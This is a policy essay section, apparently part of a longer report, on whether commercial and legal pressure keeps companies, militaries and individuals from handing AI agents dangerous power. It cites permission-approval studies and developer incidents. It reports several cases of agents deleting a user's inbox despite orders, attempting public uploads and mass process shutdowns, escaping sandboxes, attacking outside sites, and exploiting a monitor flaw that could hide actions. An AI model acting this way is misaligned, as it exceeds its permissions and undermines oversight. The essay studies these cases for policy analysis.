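Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies race to the bottom on safety, and call such races extremely common in history. In the early twentieth century, American garment makers cut corners on fire safety, and the meatpacking industry did so on food and worker safety. Similar races took place among steamboat operators in the nineteenth century, among mine owners in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and in the early years of aviation. In each case, companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was. The race stopped once regulation made companies bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider aviation a good example today, because regulators hold AI in aircraft to existing safety standards and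 can penalise companies that fall short.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They think social media companies arguably gave safety too little attention and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons for the difference. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, but researchers still dispute what harm the algorithms do. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

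If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company can find the payment and knows which product made it, much as with a car crash. The harm is more like social media's when a company's engineers gradually forget how to do the agent's job, because nobody can say when it happened and customers have nothing to complain about until something goes wrong. Market pressure is therefore weakest against AI gradually accumulating power.

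This doesn't undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they want regulation wherever the market fails. But it is a problem for the four-step argument, in which commercial interest is supposed to restrain companies where the law doesn't. Customers and courts both have trouble restraining companies when the harm falls on strangers or can't be traced.

### What companies have done so far

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI. At companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent of respondents said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at about 22 per cent (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

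The survey is a weak test of Sotala's claim, although its result looks like the reverse of what he expected. A company with revenue well below $1 billion isn't necessarily a start-up, and the survey measured how widely companies used agents, not what they allowed the agents to do. A bank with a thousand narrowly limited agents would count as scaling up, while a five-person firm that had given one agent its bank password might not.

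Only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before. Companies are expanding their use of agents before most of them see any profit from AI. Perhaps they expect profits later, or fear falling behind. But a careful company has lost little so far if its rivals aren't profiting from their agents either.

About 6 per cent of respondents said that AI brought their companies significant value and at least 5 per cent of operating profit. These companies were more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling up agents in most parts of the business. They were also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. That fits the prediction that controlling AI well is good for business, but companies with more agents may also have more trouble with them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

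*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests.

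The firm roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He and his colleagues attribute a smaller gain, about 1.46 times, to adopting AI and continuing to use it, and they caution that developers chose when to start. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

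Without pressure from a less careful competitor, this firm drifted towards the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. The officer's target was for output, and one result was that nearly a third of proposed changes received no human review.

The missing reviews did the firm no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by noticeably more bug fixes. These rough measures miss many defects, as He and colleagues point out, and a flaw can sit in code for years. But a manager who looked at them would conclude that skipping the reviews had done no harm, and the electricity company stopped checking its work orders for the same reason. The firm was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools, so other companies may move more slowly.

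Volunteers show a similar habit even without an employer's target. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most AI-assisted pull requests, or proposed code changes, were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

### What users approve

Individual users also become more permissive with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

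Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases users wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

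Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who keeps using the product. Anthropic's comparison, published in February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Most use also remained brief. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds between October and January, although the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

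Anthropic later reported that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Almost half of the people who used the text-only version had written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to let it run almost anything.

In August, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The check is probably an improvement on skipping permissions, and one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted it because tired engineers were skipping them. But many users will now get an agent that acts without their approval because its developer chose that setting. At Garner Health, managers made the choice for all 550 employees.

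Companies that want something in between may struggle to buy it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission designs and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control those guardrails.

Much of this evidence comes from a company that sells agents, so an independent survey is useful. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

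| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full control of the machine | 56.1% |
| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

Many people who readily approve small requests say they would refuse large ones, as a defender of the argument from power would predict. But these are questionnaire answers from people the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums. Anthropic's records suggest how people's practice could differ from their answers. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program also lets it open any file its user can open, so someone could sincerely say they would refuse an agent access to sensitive data when they had already granted it months earlier through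 such a rule.

People outside the software industry may find it even harder. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

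The group that set the rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved actions one by one, although the rules were meant to give people more control. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was already at work. They let through 148 excessive actions, about 60 per cent of the total, and had approved 133 of those when asked. They may have been less careful than usual because nothing real was at stake. Even so, a person formally granted nearly all the extra power the agent got, though it is hard to say that anyone had decided the agent should have it.

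### Losses so far

Companies can only learn caution from failures they hear about, and there are still few public examples of serious losses from an agent with too much access. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Anthropic has described some near misses within the company. When Claude Code couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of Anthropic's computing system and delete work running on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the agent both times. The shutdown and deletion would have been expensive, and the agent didn't need a stolen password to attempt them.

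Companies rarely have a reason to publish accounts of such losses, so the short list of known cases is weak evidence that losses are rare. It is better evidence that companies are slow to learn from each other's losses. A manager who widens an agent's permissions sees the hours saved every week but may never hear about the losses the same step caused someone else.

### Autonomy without much power

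Almost all of these figures measure how much an agent does without asking, not how much harm it could do. A coding agent in an isolated test system can work all night without approval and damage only that system, while an agent that opens the gates of a dam is dangerous even if an engineer approves every movement.

In a study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 actions by its business customers' agents from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for risk. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Agents that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few kinds of work scored high on both, and Anthropic suspected that many of the riskiest kinds were only tests.

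About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, looked irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The practitioners who responded to Salerno and colleagues made a similar distinction. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than make changes, and 82.2 per cent were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment.

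This is the best support in the recent data for the claim that companies rarely grant dangerous power. They allow a lot of autonomy where mistakes do little harm and noticeably less where they could do more. But a Claude model did the rating, and Anthropic could neither check the underlying records by hand nor see how single actions combined into longer ones. People were also involved in only 67 per cent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people give the least supervision to the work they find hardest to follow.

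Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and it is where the line between autonomy and power is least clear. An agent that edits code changes only text until somebody runs the program. The firm that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software, so a bad change that no one reviewed might lose it some clients. If the supplier of an electricity company's control software also left changes unreviewed, an agent's edits could determine how the grid behaves in a storm, even though neither company had given the agent access to any switches.

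## Deployments that are not typical

Most agents seem to have either little autonomy or little power, which supports the claim that an AI system in a typical deployment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But a single atypical deployment could cause one, and averages may not reveal such cases. In Anthropic's data, for example, the median length of Claude Code turns held steady while the longest turns grew longer.

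### The chance of at least one

Suppose 5,000 companies decide independently how much power to give their AI systems, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a dangerous grant. As with the million deployments, small chances add up, and the chance of at least one dangerous grant is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent

To bring this below 1 per cent, each company's chance would have to fall to about two in a million.

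Real companies don't decide independently. They read the same guidance, copy their competitors and buy products with the same default settings. Some companies are also much more tempted than others. In each of these invented cases, the average chance per company is still 0.1 per cent.

| Invented case | Chance of at least one dangerous grant | Typical number of grants if there are any |
|---|---|---|
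| All 5,000 decide independently | 99.3% | About 5 |
| All 5,000 copy one decision | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| Ten have a 50% chance each and the rest have none | 99.9% | About 5 |

If companies copy each other, they are much less likely to grant an AI dangerous power, but if it happens, every company does it. The last case is probably the most realistic, because a few organisations have far stronger reasons than the rest to take the risk. A survey of typical companies would find nothing wrong in that case, because 4,990 of the companies are perfectly safe.

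One dangerous grant of power may also not be enough to cause a catastrophe, because people might notice the trouble early and take the power back. If each such grant had a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the companies acted independently, the total chance would be about 4.9 per cent. A catastrophe could therefore be unlikely even if a dangerous grant were almost certain. Much then depends on which organisations are the exceptions, and on whether fear of lawsuits or lost business restrains them.

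### Developers that automate their own research

The companies that build the leading models have the strongest commercial reason to let AI improve AI. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes what Anthropic told investors before its planned stock market listing. The company said that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next, and that this is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". In April 2026, its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its staff costs, excluding pay in shares.

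Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. In June it put the figure at 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also rates its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and that none had reached AL5.

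OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers worked. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

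These figures all come from the companies themselves, and nobody can combine them into one measure. Anthropic used its own models to produce its ratings from internal records such as chat messages. OpenAI counts hours, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full day to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI says its overall pace of research probably won't keep up with such numbers.

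People still make the important choices at both companies. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents write. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

But human involvement now slows agents down. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If every response came instantly, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. Some of that waiting probably delays no work, because an employee may leave a session open over lunch. Even so, a company in a race has a reason to reduce this waiting, and the easiest way is to have its agents stop asking people.

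Much of the supervision is already automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 over the month. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Nobody could read a billion decisions, so automated monitoring is probably better than any manual alternative, but it makes human control of the research depend on the monitors working.

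OpenAI's safeguards didn't always work. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw they found that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

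In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, METR objects that Anthropic overlooks how much research could speed up before AI does all of it. A company could keep a person in charge of every project and still produce new models faster than anyone could test them. METR would therefore disagree with a defender of the argument from power who said that none of this matters until people leave the process altogether.

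Anthropic acknowledges that danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. It also warned that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Such filings normally list many risks, partly to protect the company from investors who might later claim they weren't warned. Still, the warnings suggest that Anthropic is automating its research despite knowing the danger.

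The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the threat of lost business discourages caution, because a company that automates its research too slowly loses customers to one with better models, and customers cannot tell how either company supervised the work.

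Liability still gives Anthropic some reason to prevent harm. The company tells investors that customers might sue over harm done by an agent they set up themselves, and that the law on such cases is unsettled, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Anthropic also has a lot to lose. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and CBS News says investors may value it at over $1 trillion. It could therefore pay a much larger judgment than the $50 billion company that would let an agent control an electricity grid.

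But only someone who has been harmed can sue. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might have a claim. Research inside the company injures nobody at the time. If a flaw passed through four generations of models before it hurt anyone, the victim would have to trace the flaw back through research done largely by AI systems. Liability can therefore encourage a developer to keep its agents away from other people's computers, but it does much less to slow the research.

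### How long developers hold back

Developers did hold back in 2026, sometimes making considerable sacrifices. OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

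OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, covering its most capable models, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

OpenAI chose to give up a product launch, at least for a time, over behaviour it had seen only in its own tests, and no court had ordered it to. This is good evidence that commercial caution restrains companies. A model that ignores its limits would also have been a poor product, so holding it back served both the company's commercial interest and the public's interest.

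The restrictions slowed research less than one might expect, because OpenAI could use its chips for other models. On 7 August it confined Astra, its most capable model, to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing power it used for training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. Its use on other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

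OpenAI pointed this out itself, and suggested that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where restricted computing power goes. The change may still have made the research safer, if the other models were less dangerous. But it did little to slow the company down, and progress on a weaker model can later help with a stronger one.

The September pause lasted 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

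The pause was for repairs, so restarting after them isn't evidence of recklessness. But the repairs dealt with the escape routes that the test agents had found. They didn't remove whatever made earlier agents look for a way out, and a more capable model may find routes that the test agents missed.

Anthropic used to say it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It still paused some of its work that summer, but without the pledge it would decide each time with its competitors in mind.

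In June, Anthropic called instead for a global system that could slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, and that outsiders could verify. In September, Amodei repeated the call for an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the replies in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that AI companies could manage this on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said developers should rely on independent evaluators to check that their models are safe. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

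Developers are in much the same position as the two delivery firms that stopped checking their agents' work. Each developer may sincerely prefer that everyone slow down, but still refuse to slow down alone. Mowshowitz thinks the October filing confirms this, because in it Anthropic commits to letting evaluators work inside the company but makes the rest of its plan depend on the whole industry.

Outsiders also know about most of these events only because the companies disclosed them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed this. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the following week OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour and released six. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used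 for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. That may be an underestimate, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Both companies have become more open, but customers and courts can't respond to incidents they don't know about.

### Armed forces

Armed forces can deliberately give an AI system great power, and the usual restraints hardly apply to them. In the United States, people generally can't sue the government over combat in wartime. The Supreme Court also limited claims against suppliers in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which arose from the death of a military helicopter pilot. A supplier can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

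An army has no customers to lose either, but as Sotala's list of routes suggests, it can be desperate to avoid defeat, which may push it towards whichever system reacts fastest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is optimistic about competition between countries, but it leaves out military AI, and its reasons for optimism don't extend there. They argue that if a country adopts AI carelessly, most of the accidents will happen at home, so it has no straightforward reason to race. They give the example of nuclear power, whose accidents hurt people who lived nearby and turned them against it, and no arms race followed. Nuclear weapons, which are meant to do their harm elsewhere, did produce an arms race.

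The danger also doesn't require an especially capable system. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. An AI system that controlled such an arsenal, or advised the person who did, could cause a catastrophe through a simple mistake, such as reading a flock of birds as incoming missiles.

Under the US Defense Department's January 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a human does not have to approve every strike. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle.

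Ukraine's drones, for example, have become more autonomous under this kind of pressure. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers added software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight. In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army that kept a pilot in control to the end would need roughly five times as many drones for the same number of hits.

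Such a drone carries one small warhead, and a person normally still chooses the target, so this is very far from a catastrophe. But armies could be as tempted to let drones choose targets as to let them steer themselves. If jamming also made it hard for pilots to find targets, an army whose drones found their own would have the advantage, and its enemy would have to consider doing the same.

Armies have a different reason for caution, because commanders want weapons that obey them. A weapon that fires on its own side is worse than none, and armies have long experience of testing equipment and controlling who may use it. This restrains the use of unreliable weapons, but it is a weaker restraint on a system that has been reliable for years, because commanders would trust such a system with more responsibility.

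Military customers can also affect what developers allow. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic lists the Pentagon among the business risks in its filing. A developer that limits how armed forces may use its models risks losing their contracts to a developer with fewer limits. So of the two checks in the four-step argument, liability hardly restrains armed forces, and the threat of lost business falls mainly on suppliers that refuse some of their requests.

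### Individuals and open models

An individual can give an agent access to everything on a personal computer without asking a manager, a lawyer or an insurer. The safety researcher whose agent began deleting her inbox had done more or less that, and she suffered the loss herself. People have good reason to be careful when their own messages and money are at risk, but less reason to worry about strangers, such as the gym member whom someone else's assistant removed from a waiting list.

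Liability does little to deter serious harm of this kind, because most people couldn't pay the damages. The threat of losing customers doesn't restrain a person who has none, but it can restrain the agent's developer, which could lose users if its product becomes known for deleting inboxes. The developer can also block dangerous requests and close accounts.

Anyone can download an open model's trained parameters and run the model on a private or rented computer, where its developer can't see what it does. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. If somebody finds a dangerous fault later, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.

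The best open models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the annual AI Index, found that the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. If this refers to scores on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, the lead was about 50 points, which means people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 per cent of the time.

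Voters on a leaderboard mostly judge ordinary answers, so their votes may understate how much models differ on difficult work. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September. Xiaomi said that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index. That gap could matter a lot for a task such as breaking into a well-defended network. It may also be temporary, since open models keep improving and may eventually do what only closed models can do today.

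Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless support open models, because they worry most about concentrated control and think wider access makes society more resilient. But they acknowledge that if they are wrong about superintelligence, the same openness could release a system that nobody can control.

They also doubt that developers could prevent misuse by keeping models closed. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, and in checks on people who order materials that could go into a biological weapon. Defenders can also use AI, as Google has done with language models to find flaws in open-source software before attackers do.

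This works only if defenders distribute their repairs in time. While testing its own security, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them it was. Most users therefore went without the repair for more than half a year. If an open model had been able to find the flaw during that time, anyone running the model could have used the flaw to attack those users.

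Sotala's later list of reasons someone might release an AI system includes crime or terrorism, which is particularly hard to reconcile with the four-step argument. Criminals with an open model have no reputation to protect and intend to avoid the courts. Criminal law may deter some of them, but it has never deterred all of them.

The risk grows as more people use these models. If ten million people ran capable open models and one in a million tried to cause a disaster, there would probably be about ten attempts, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 20,000. These figures are invented too, and almost all such attempts might fail. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial rarely completed the full sequence of tasks, with or without AI.

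The best protection against individuals is that most of them have few resources. A developer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model at once, while someone with one rented server can run only a handful. That limits how much hacking or research an individual can do, but it protects less against a weapon that spreads by itself. This protection would also weaken as more efficient software let the same server do more work.
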